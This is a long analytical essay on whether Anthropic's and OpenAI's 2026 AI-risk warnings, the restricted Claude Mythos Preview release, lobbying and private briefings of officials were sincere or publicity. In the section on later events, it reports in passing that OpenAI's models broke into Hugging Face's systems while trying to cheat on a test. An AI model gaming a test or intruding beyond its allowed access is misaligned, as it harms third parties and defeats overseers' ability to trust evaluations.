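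Anthropic's record-keeping gave critics further grounds for complaint. It had promised to publish the details behind its cryptographic hashes within 135 days of reporting a flaw. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found in late July that more than 150 findings had passed their deadlines without any update. When the update came in August, the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger showed 202. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported flaws were duplicates. Garrity also took the 245 withdrawn entries as a reason to doubt the share of findings judged real, but that inference is weak because Anthropic withdraws an entry whenever an edit to its text produces a new hash.

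Schneier's boldest claim was that Mythos is no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A reader replied on his blog that nobody could know this without the data Anthropic was withholding. Evidence from partners and other companies is mixed. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. But the startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large body of code. Epoch AI judged that Mythos was clearly much better at exploiting vulnerabilities, but that its advantage in finding them was unclear.

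Results from the UK's AI Security Institute support that second judgement. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time in the institute's hardest category of hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, conceded that the cyber findings looked real. He has long criticised Anthropic, so his concession is stronger evidence than another partner's praise.

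It is harder to say how dangerous the abilities were in practice. By July, Garrity could confirm that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 published flaws found with AI, about the same proportion as for flaws in general. They had exploited one of the 126 he traced to Glasswing. He concluded that the dangers had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". But his figures do not refute Anthropic's warning, because there would also be few attacks if the restriction had worked as intended, so that maintainers heard about flaws first and attackers did not have the model.

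Later events supported one of Anthropic's predictions. In April it wrote that it would "not be long" before other developers had similar abilities. In late July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. According to Epoch AI's (2026) analysis of that month's vulnerability reports, the models had chained together at least three previously unknown flaws. Epoch AI also counted about 2,500 serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations in July, roughly five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, though more people were also searching for flaws by then.

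Marcus's account of the June release leaves out that Anthropic had written in April that its eventual goal was to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, so the release was not a reversal. It also leaves out that the public did not get the restricted abilities, if Fable 5's safeguards worked. It is still awkward that the company went so quickly from having no adequate safeguards to having them. Outsiders had to take its word for the improvement, and most of the flaws it had reported by May were still unpatched when it last gave figures before the release.

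### Costly signalling

Anthropic's defenders point to the revenue it gave up and argue that a company that only wanted attention would have sold the model. Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal. It is believable only if bluffers would lose too much by sending it. Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973 with the example of education. Employers can infer from a degree that someone is able, even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that earning one is much harder for less able people.

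Withholding a model can be put in the same terms. Let *R* be the revenue a company loses by withholding, *G* what it gains in reputation, and *H* the harm it avoids if the model really is dangerous, such as lawsuits or blame for a disaster. A company with a dangerous model does better by withholding it if *G* + *H* is greater than *R*. A company with a harmless model avoids no harm, so it does better by withholding only if *G* alone is greater than *R*. Withholding therefore separates the two only when

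*G* < *R* < *G* + *H*

Suppose, with invented figures, that withholding a model costs a company $100 million in revenue, and that releasing a dangerous one would cause the company $80 million of harm. If withholding brings a reputational gain of $40 million, a company with a dangerous model gains $20 million overall by withholding it, while a company with a harmless model would lose $60 million. Observers can then infer that a withheld model is dangerous. If the reputational gain is $130 million, both companies profit from withholding, so observers can't infer anything about the model from that decision.

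Nobody outside Anthropic knows which case it was in, because the company has not published an estimate of the revenue it gave up. The usage credits it promised are a poor substitute for that estimate, because computing time costs a company less to provide than it charges customers. After the credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that they sent to the model and $125 per million that it wrote, so the restricted model had paying customers too. The general release came nine weeks after the announcement, so Anthropic postponed much of the revenue rather than losing it. But rivals catch up within months in this market, so even a short delay could have been expensive.

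The gain is just as uncertain. Marcus linked the rise in Anthropic's valuation to the warnings, but investors may have been responding to a better model, which an ordinary launch would also have revealed. *G* should include only the part of the rise that came from the restraint.

Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, argued that no other AI company had seen its warnings "turned against it quite so brutally", because the government forced Anthropic's leading models off the market in June. If Anthropic's warnings contributed to that decision, they hurt the company. But that harm makes the warnings credible only if Anthropic expected it when it gave them, and nothing published shows that Anthropic foresaw it in April.

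The prospect of outside testing makes bluffing less attractive, because a company with an ordinary model keeps its reputational gain only until someone tries the model and finds it ordinary. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to a government institute that publishes its own results, and to dozens of organisations that could compare it with their existing tools. This is better evidence of good faith than the lost revenue, but it bears mainly on the model's abilities, and a company that is truthful about those can still choose the precautions that make it look best.

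## Joint warnings, lobbying and paid campaigns by AI companies

A warning from one AI company is easy to dismiss as marketing, but the same warning from two rivals sounds more credible because competitors seldom help each other and each could expose the other's exaggerations. Their agreement is extra evidence only if they reached their views separately. OpenAI and Anthropic issued similar warnings within days of each other in June and September 2026, and by September they were also talking to each other in private.

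American law is more lenient toward companies that coordinate their messages than toward government agencies that conceal their role in messages delivered by private parties. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), a group of railroads had hired a publicity firm to turn the public and lawmakers against the trucking industry, partly with material that seemed to come from independent groups. The Supreme Court held that competition law did not forbid the campaign, because the railroads were trying to influence legislation. By the same reasoning, AI companies can agree on what to tell Congress about risk. An agreement to build models more slowly is legally riskier, because agreements among rivals to produce less can violate competition law.

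### The June papers

On June 3, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation that reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement", by which it meant AI speeding up the development of AI. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* the same week. On June 8, Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, published a plan for the company, *Built for broad benefit* (2026).

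Some news reports made these papers sound more drastic than they were. The full headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, included the claim that the company was urging a global pause. Anthropic wrote only that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that it expected to do so itself if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. Altman and Pachocki wanted an international organisation that could, among other things, make it possible to slow development "when needed". Neither company promised to slow down on its own.

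Anthropic explained its condition by arguing that if one company paused alone, another would take the lead. If several agreed to pause, one could cheat, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. A credible pause would also need rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides. These difficulties are real, but the condition also meant that Anthropic would not have to give anything up until someone built a verification system that did not yet exist. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both said earlier that year that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone.

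The evidence in Anthropic's paper was mostly about the company's own productivity. Its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In one recurring test, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautioned that counting lines of code almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, and that people were still much better at choosing which problems to work on. The same figures could help sell Claude, because the abilities that alarm people worried about losing control of AI also attract customers who want software written. The paper's content therefore reveals little about why Anthropic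 published it.

The timing drew more suspicion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out that within two weeks both companies had also released their most powerful models yet and confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Investors already valued Anthropic at almost $1 trillion. The model releases mean little, because these companies release models so often that almost any warning will fall close to a launch. The filings are more telling, since a company files for its first listing only once. But preparing a listing takes months, and Anthropic's paper used data from May, so the company could not have published it in that form much earlier.

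OpenAI and Anthropic probably did not coordinate their message in June. The best evidence is that they disagreed on the main practical question, whether anyone should be able to stop a release. Companies that had worked out a common position would probably have settled that first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* compares their proposals. Under OpenAI's, an evaluator could not block a model. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a system like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. It published the proposal alongside *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A simpler explanation for the companies' shared theme is that both were watching AI take over more of their own research.

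### From a resignation to the Security Council

The idea of a verified slowdown was still being discussed in late July, when Fortune (2026) reported on a letter calling for ways to check that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on September 8 that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly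 that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

Coxon denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt". His denial is weak evidence by itself, but a company planning a publicity campaign would probably not arrange for a departing researcher to accuse it of recklessness and a senior employee to agree.

OpenAI responded to the new mood the next day, when its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills, and said it had changed its mind because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. He also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

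In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a 3,800-word essay published on September 12, Amodei (2026) argued for a slowdown so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In June, Anthropic had wanted only the option of a slowdown. Amodei acknowledged that the company's earlier warnings had led to accusations of hype and regulatory capture (bending regulation to a company's own advantage). Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, quickly backed him.

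Eleven days later, Altman and Amodei addressed the United Nations Security Council at a session France had convened. Amodei said that AI, if managed badly, could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei added that Anthropic believed it had "the best track record in the industry" for preventing such risks, so he was recommending his company over its competitors as well as warning the council about AI. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had released new models since their calls to "pace the frontier".

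Governments disagreed about the warning. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the council, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or create new global governance, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). President Trump had already called the fears a hoax. Since the White House publicly rejected the warning, it is much more likely that the companies had not agreed on it with the White House than that they had. Miliband's support shows only that his government liked the message, and he could have formed that view after hearing it.

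### What the companies told one another

At a briefing in Washington on September 15, Lehane said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Bloomberg's account appears in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). If Lehane was right, this work began before Amodei's essay and probably before Coxon resigned, so neither event explains why it started.

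In his September 9 post, he had written that OpenAI "will work with other frontier labs" on standards, which sounds like a plan. By his later account, the companies were probably already talking when he wrote it. OpenAI representatives have since told reporters that they discussed pausing development with other companies, including Anthropic and Google. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions, so this account comes only from OpenAI.

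Each company put its name to similar demands, and Altman endorsed Amodei's essay, so their public agreement is clear. OpenAI's statements also show that the companies talked privately about safety, but not that those talks led to an agreement to slow down, let alone an agreement on what to say in public. Altman could have endorsed the essay after a phone call with Amodei or after simply reading it.

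Lehane argued that the three companies did not need an antitrust exemption to coordinate on safety, and cited the airline industry as a precedent. The comparison works well for sharing reports of accidents and near misses, but less well for a pause, which is more like airlines agreeing to fly fewer planes.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies exchange information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Sharing this information would still fall short of agreeing to slow down. American antitrust regulators were already signalling doubts about an exemption, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The legal uncertainty gives the companies an innocent reason to say little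 about their talks, so their silence is weak evidence of a secret deal.

### What they stood to gain

Two companies can also give the same warning without talking to each other, if both would profit from it. Garance Burke of the Associated Press examined that possibility in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News. She suggested that the companies were motivated by political goals before the November midterm elections and by the money they and their investors could make from the coming share listings. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told her that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Burke did not cite internal documents to support these judgements.

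Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, made the commercial case most bluntly, saying the big companies were building "a wall or a moat" and "using the safety as the reason." Hürriyet Daily News quoted him in *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), a shorter version of Burke's story.

Safety talk could keep out competitors by leading to regulation that small companies cannot afford to follow. Lehane's proposals don't fit this well, because he wanted the federal rules to cover only the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable models, and to exempt startups. Safety talk could also keep competitors out through reputation. Rolfes thought that investors, chipmakers and cloud companies would direct money and computing power to whichever developers looked safest. That could happen without any new law, so exempting startups would not prevent it.

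Still, telling investors that a product may endanger humanity could deter them from buying shares, especially in a nervous market. A listing also gives companies a legal reason to discuss danger. American securities law can make a company liable if it leaves important risks out of the documents it uses to sell shares, and an executive who sounded much calmer in public than in those documents would invite lawsuits. Sincere and cynical executives would both have reason to issue warnings before a listing, so the timing is weak evidence of their motives.

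Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that Amodei's concern was genuine. He objected to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Anthropic was preparing to go public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. If every company slowed down equally, the leader would keep its lead. By that reasoning, OpenAI's support is better evidence of real worry than Anthropic's, since Karpf thought OpenAI was losing. But a company that is behind may also welcome a slowdown as a chance to catch up.

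Anthropic replied to Burke that it had been calling for regulation for several years, which is true. Amodei's essay links to his Senate testimony from July 2023, almost three years before the company filed to go public. The listing therefore can't explain why Anthropic holds this view, though it might explain why its warnings became so frequent and prominent in 2026.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. In November, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and described voluntary actions that Anthropic had taken towards them. Steps that set a company back in a close race, such as pausing training, are better evidence of sincerity than the conditional offers of June, but a company could still accept a short delay to gain goodwill.

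### What the warnings leave out

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team and is now at the University of California, Berkeley, told Burke that talk of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, was drawing attention away from dangers that already exist. These included mass surveillance, the environmental cost of data centres, hacking by poorly controlled models, and above all war. AI systems in military use, she said, "are already used to kill people." She thinks the shift in attention is more comfortable for the industry.

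Amodei's September essay partly supports her view. Near the start, he listed the main risks as loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. He did not include military use or surveillance in that list, and neither appears in Lehane's post. A government that buys AI for its armed forces is also an important customer, which gives a developer a reason to prefer other topics.

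Her point is weaker on hacking, because Lehane wanted a legal duty for companies to notify the victims when a model breaks into another organisation's systems during testing, as OpenAI's had done that summer. Anthropic also briefly mentioned "authoritarian surveillance of whole populations" as a possible use of advanced AI in its June paper. War remained a subject of public debate too. At the United Nations the same week, Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "killer robots" and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warned that AI might soon make decisions on the battlefield.

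Shoker mainly criticizes the effect of the warnings, and the criticism could be right even if the executives believe what they say. Calling the omission narrative management would also require evidence that the companies chose to focus on existential risk to avoid the other subjects. In the replies Burke quoted, neither company addressed military use or surveillance.

### Lobbying and election money

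Companies also pay to spread their views, and US law requires those that lobby Congress or federal agencies to report their lobbying spending every quarter. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023, $1.76 million for 2024 and about $3 million for 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and a little over $3 million for the same years. The reports list the bills and subjects that lobbyists raised but not the arguments they made, so they do not show whether a lobbyist described a model as dangerous or safe. They also generally exclude spending on essays and advertising for the public.

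Election spending by the industry has gone to opposing sides.

| Group | Early funding | Known backers | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million raised in 2025, by its own count | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; others | One national AI policy in place of differing state laws |
| Public First Action | $20 million from one donor in February 2026 | Anthropic | Candidates who favour AI safeguards |

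These figures date from before most of the 2026 campaign, so they understate what the two sides raised for the November elections.

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of frontier models. In September Lehane listed the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI had supported. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave his own money rather than the company's, so OpenAI did not strictly contradict itself, but he had helped pay for a campaign against the sponsor of a law for which the company was taking credit.

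Super PACs must disclose their donors, but political nonprofits such as Public First Action generally don't have to. Anthropic's gift to Public First Action became public because Anthropic announced it. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which in late 2025 announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a national AI policy. Advertisements from either nonprofit may name the group without naming its donors.

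Wealthy people also promote the opposite message, that the risks are exaggerated. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity was "a profound category error". Leading the Future campaigns mainly over who should regulate AI, and someone could take the dangers seriously and still prefer a single national law, so not all of the group's money should be counted as spending on that message.

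In the same essay, Andreessen used the economist Bruce Yandle's observation that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol. The Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and the bootleggers wanted the customers. Andreessen compared AI executives who ask for regulation to the bootleggers. But his firm invests in AI companies that regulation could make less profitable, so he also has a financial interest in whether AI is regulated.

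## Private briefings of officials around Claude Mythos Preview

AI companies also give warnings in private. Anthropic began briefing US officials on Claude Mythos Preview before it announced the model on April 7, 2026. Reporters have identified many of these contacts, but they have learned far more about who met whom than about what anyone said. Much of their information comes from anonymous sources.

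### Before the announcement

On March 29, nine days before the launch, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that its unreleased model made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely in 2026". Axios credited "top AI and government officials" for its account of the coming models but did not name their companies or agencies, so it is unclear whether any of them worked for Anthropic. If one did, the company may have wanted its private warning published. Fortune had also obtained an unpublished Anthropic blog post that described the model as far ahead of all others in cyber capabilities.

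On a call about a week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. The executives included Amodei, Altman and the heads of Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) relayed this account from a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. Anthropic declined to comment on the call.

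*How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, added details in May, also from unnamed sources. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had joined the call, and an earlier White House briefing had helped to alarm Vance. He feared attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and told the executives, "We all need to work together on this." He was asking for cooperation on security, and nothing in the account suggests that he asked for help with public statements.

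The date of the call matters because, if it came after the launch, Vance could have been reacting to Anthropic's announcement. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* put it in the same week as a report that unauthorised users had accessed the model through an outside vendor, which suggests a later date. But CNBC had already reported a call by April 10, so the earlier date is probably right unless there were two calls.

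An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the company had briefed senior government officials on everything the model could do, in both attack and defence, before any outside release, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. The spokesperson said that "bringing government into the loop early" had been a priority.

Which agencies took part is less certain. An anonymous company official told Bloomberg that the talks had included staff of CAISI and of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks. The Miami Herald ran the story as *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*.

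Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had defended OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, confirmed the briefings on the record in mid-April. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The government has to know about this stuff," because private companies were now building things that affected national security. He promised that Anthropic would brief officials on its next models too.

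### The meeting with the bank chiefs

At 8 a.m. on the day of the launch, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of seven large banks at the Treasury. The best record is the Federal Reserve's *Chair Powell's calendar* (2026), which lists a half-hour meeting with the chief executives of Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, BNY, State Street and Morgan Stanley, but no topic. The first press reports named only five of the seven.

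The meeting's topic first came from unnamed sources, who said in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) that the officials wanted to make sure banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting themselves. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then confirmed the meeting on Fox News on April 10, saying that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

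The meeting took place on launch day. The Treasury almost certainly arranged it before Anthropic's announcement, using information it already had, since one of the sources quoted by OODA Loop said the executives got the call at a dinner early that week. The timing might suggest that the Treasury and Anthropic planned the two events together, but Hassett said the bankers were already in town for other meetings. Bloomberg reported that many had come for a gathering of the Financial Services Forum, their lobbying group.

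The Treasury probably had not used the model itself. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that it was still trying to get access a week later. Bessent may have relied on Anthropic's briefing, on another agency's tests, or on the banks. Mueller's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (2026) reported that financial institutions had warned that advanced models could endanger critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems. One of these, Fedwire, moved more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. If Mueller's unnamed sources were right, the official warning to the banks partly repeated concerns that the banks had raised with the Treasury.

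Reports also differ on what the officials asked the banks to do. According to the first accounts, the officials told the banks to take precautions. Bloomberg later reported that they urged the banks to use Mythos itself to look for weaknesses in their systems. That is sensible security advice, but in giving it, the country's two most senior financial officials would also have been recommending Anthropic's product.

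### The White House meeting and the later briefings

On April 17 Amodei went to the White House for a meeting. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, took part, according to sources quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*. In a statement, Anthropic described "a productive discussion" about cybersecurity, America's lead in AI and AI safety. The White House, in its own statement, called the meeting "productive and constructive" and mentioned "shared approaches and protocols" for handling the technology.

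The repeated word and a source's remark that Bessent wanted everyone "on the same page" are weak evidence of message coordination. Officials call most meetings "productive" unless they go badly, and the rest of the two statements differed. A Trump adviser told Axios, much more rudely, that the purpose was for Wiles to hear Amodei out, decide what was nonsense and find a way forward.

In the weeks after the launch, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to House Homeland Security Committee staff. A committee aide described the briefings anonymously in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the company's briefing and said it regularly held such sessions.

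A classified briefing is of little use to a company that mainly wants people to repeat its message, because attendees can't discuss the secret parts. But they can still sound worried in public. After a separate demonstration of models with their safeguards broken, Representative August Pfluger told reporters that what he had just seen was "very scary".

On May 7 and 8, Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies, and in mid-May its executives briefed members of the House committee. The dates come from Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*, which relied on unnamed sources for the agency sessions.

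Anthropic held those sessions partly because the White House had given the information officers little guidance. Many federal technology leaders had complained about this in private, according to five unnamed people cited in Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026). One of the five said there had been "zero communication on the topic" from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). Another described a general ban on further dealings with Anthropic. A more sympathetic source said concerns varied between agencies and that ONCD had sometimes lobbied for wider access to such models. Still, if the White House and Anthropic had been running a joint publicity campaign, the White House would probably have told its own technology chiefs something about the model.

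### Whether CISA had the model

An Anthropic official said that the company had briefed CISA, but two sources in Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* said that the agency could not use the model. Both statements can be true, because officials can be briefed on a model without having access to it. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, also joined early calls between ONCD and industry, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), though one source said that he had little influence.

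CISA got full access only in June, according to two unnamed people cited in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). The agency declined to comment on Mythos in April and did not answer later requests, so the claim that Anthropic briefed it before the launch still depends on the unnamed company official's account.

Anthropic could fairly say that, in the April briefing, it had warned the agency responsible for defending civilian networks. But because of the delay, the agency had to rely on other people's evidence for about two months, while some private companies were already running the model on their own systems.

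### How a private warning became public proof

The warning reached the public in stages, and at each stage it seemed to gain support:

1. Anthropic told officials what the model could do.
2. Officials called in the technology executives and then the bankers.
3. On April 9 unnamed people told Bloomberg about the bank meeting.
4. On April 10 Hassett confirmed it on television.
5. Journalists cited the meeting as evidence that the danger was real.

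In *Bessent and Powell’s A.I. Anxiety*, published in the New York Times newsletter DealBook, Sorkin (2026) acknowledged that some sceptics had called Anthropic's move fearmongering or marketing, but wrote that the reports of the meeting "underscored real-world concerns about ever more capable A.I." A week later, Bloomberg described the same meeting as "signaling the seriousness of U.S. government concerns".

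Bloomberg's wording is easier to defend. A meeting shows that officials are concerned, but it is evidence that a model is dangerous only to the extent that they have good grounds for concern. If their evidence came from Anthropic, a reader who treats their concern as separate support for the company's warning is partly counting the same claim twice. Officials also have good reason to act on small risks. A half-hour meeting takes little time compared with the damage a successful attack on a major bank could do, so a careful Treasury secretary might call a meeting even if he thought an attack unlikely.

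Some of Bloomberg's sources said that Powell's presence at the meeting showed that the concern was about the financial system and had nothing to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. This may well be true, but it was also a useful claim for anyone who wanted the public to take the warning seriously. Readers could not tell who had made it, since the seven bankers, the two officials and their staffs could all have known about the meeting, and nobody has publicly identified the sources.

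Other countries' reactions can mislead in the same way. Officials from Canada's finance ministry and central bank met with bank executives on April 10, and a ministry spokesperson confirmed that Anthropic's model had come up. This was the day after news of the Washington meeting broke, so the Canadian meeting should not count as a fully separate confirmation, though the Canadians may have had their own information.

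In May, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was asked about Mythos at a conference (Milken Institute, 2026). He called the model "very good at identifying cyber vulnerabilities" and, as evidence, cited companies' public disclosures that it could find them. By then, some of those disclosures came from organisations that had used the model. But someone who heard only that a White House adviser had vouched for Mythos might have assumed he was relying on secret government tests.

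Some evidence that could confirm or correct Anthropic's claims came from outside the company. CAISI was reportedly testing the model by April, and the UK AI Security Institute had published its own results. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was using the model. The bank meeting could not help check Anthropic's claims, because the public never learned what evidence Bessent and Powell had relied on.

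### Briefing or narrative management

Most of these contacts look like government briefings. Banks could use the information to search their systems, information officers to speed up repairs, and congressional staff to work on legislation. The little that is known of the private message also resembles the public one. Anthropic told officials that the model made large attacks more likely, and it said publicly that the consequences for the economy and national security could be severe.

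At a conference the week after the launch, Clark played the model down slightly, saying that Mythos was ahead of the curve but not a "special model" (Fortune, 2026). A company that wanted only to spread alarm would be unlikely to describe its model that way, although the remark also fitted Anthropic's argument that rivals would soon catch up.

The public heard about official alarm without learning how much of it came from Anthropic. The company didn't hide its role. Its launch announcement mentioned discussions with the government, and its staff confirmed the briefings within days. Bloomberg's report on the bank meeting also mentioned the discussions. A careful reader could have connected them to the officials' alarm, but the headlines were about Bessent and Powell.

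Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic told officials about the model's limits. Anthropic published a good deal of evidence of them in its technical documents, including a failed exploit, and may have shown officials the same material. If it described only the successes, officials may have come away more frightened than the full record justified.

### Hostility and benefit

The best reason to doubt collusion is that much of the government was fighting Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk and was defending the label in court, and President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using its products. Several people refused to discuss Mythos with Axios in April because of the lawsuit.

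In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, an unnamed administration official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and said, "They're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government." David Sacks publicly doubted that the model was an existential threat. The people involved had probably not agreed on a message, since they contradicted one another so freely.

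This argument has limits, however, because the government was divided. The Pentagon's hostility makes a government-wide agreement very unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against an agreement with the Treasury or the White House staff, who wanted access to the model. Before the April 17 meeting, both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with other agencies, according to a source familiar with the negotiations. An official told Axios that there was progress with the White House but none with the Pentagon.

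Officials also had their own reasons to sound alarmed. A dangerous model gave them grounds for controlling how companies released AI, and gave Cairncross's office the job of leading the response. Their warnings could therefore have matched Anthropic's without any agreement between officials and the company.

Anthropic benefited. The unnamed official who complained about friendly ears added, "They're succeeding." Within ten days of the launch, the company's chief executive had visited the White House, civilian agencies were asking for the model, and banks were testing it with official encouragement. A Bloomberg editorial, *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), praised the briefings as part of a "public-spirited process".

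That benefit does not show that Anthropic briefed officials in order to get it. A company that had found such abilities and told nobody in government would have deserved severe criticism. Alarming officials was also risky for Anthropic, because they might restrict its products, as they did in June. If publicity had been the only aim, the public announcement alone could have brought plenty.

### Whether anyone agreed on wording or timing

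The reports on these meetings establish that Anthropic and officials exchanged information and discussed access to the model. None of them documents an agreement between Anthropic and an official about the wording or timing of either side's public statements.

Hassett came closest to describing an agreement. He said on Fox News that the administration's precautions included Anthropic "agreeing to hold back the public release of the model" until officials had "figured everything out". Taken literally, this means that the company and the government had agreed on when to release Mythos to the public, but they could have done so without discussing what to tell the public.

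Anthropic presented the restriction as its own decision and had no immediate comment for Bloomberg's story. Hassett may have been describing a real commitment, or giving the administration some credit for a choice the company had already made. The Wall Street Journal's reporting from May fits the second explanation slightly better, because by then officials were asking Anthropic not to give the model to more organisations. They would have had less need to ask if the two sides had settled the terms of its release in April.

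## Government testing and control over what is published

Officials who test a model themselves don't have to rely on the developer's claims about what it can do. The public benefits only if someone publishes the results, which can be held up at several stages before publication.

The developer decides whether to give a government evaluator the model, which version to give, and on what terms. The evaluator runs its tests and may show the developer what it found, so that the developer can fix problems or point out mistakes. Either side may then cut passages that would reveal secrets. The evaluator can publish the results under its own name, the developer can report them in its system card, or the results can remain known only to the company and the officials.

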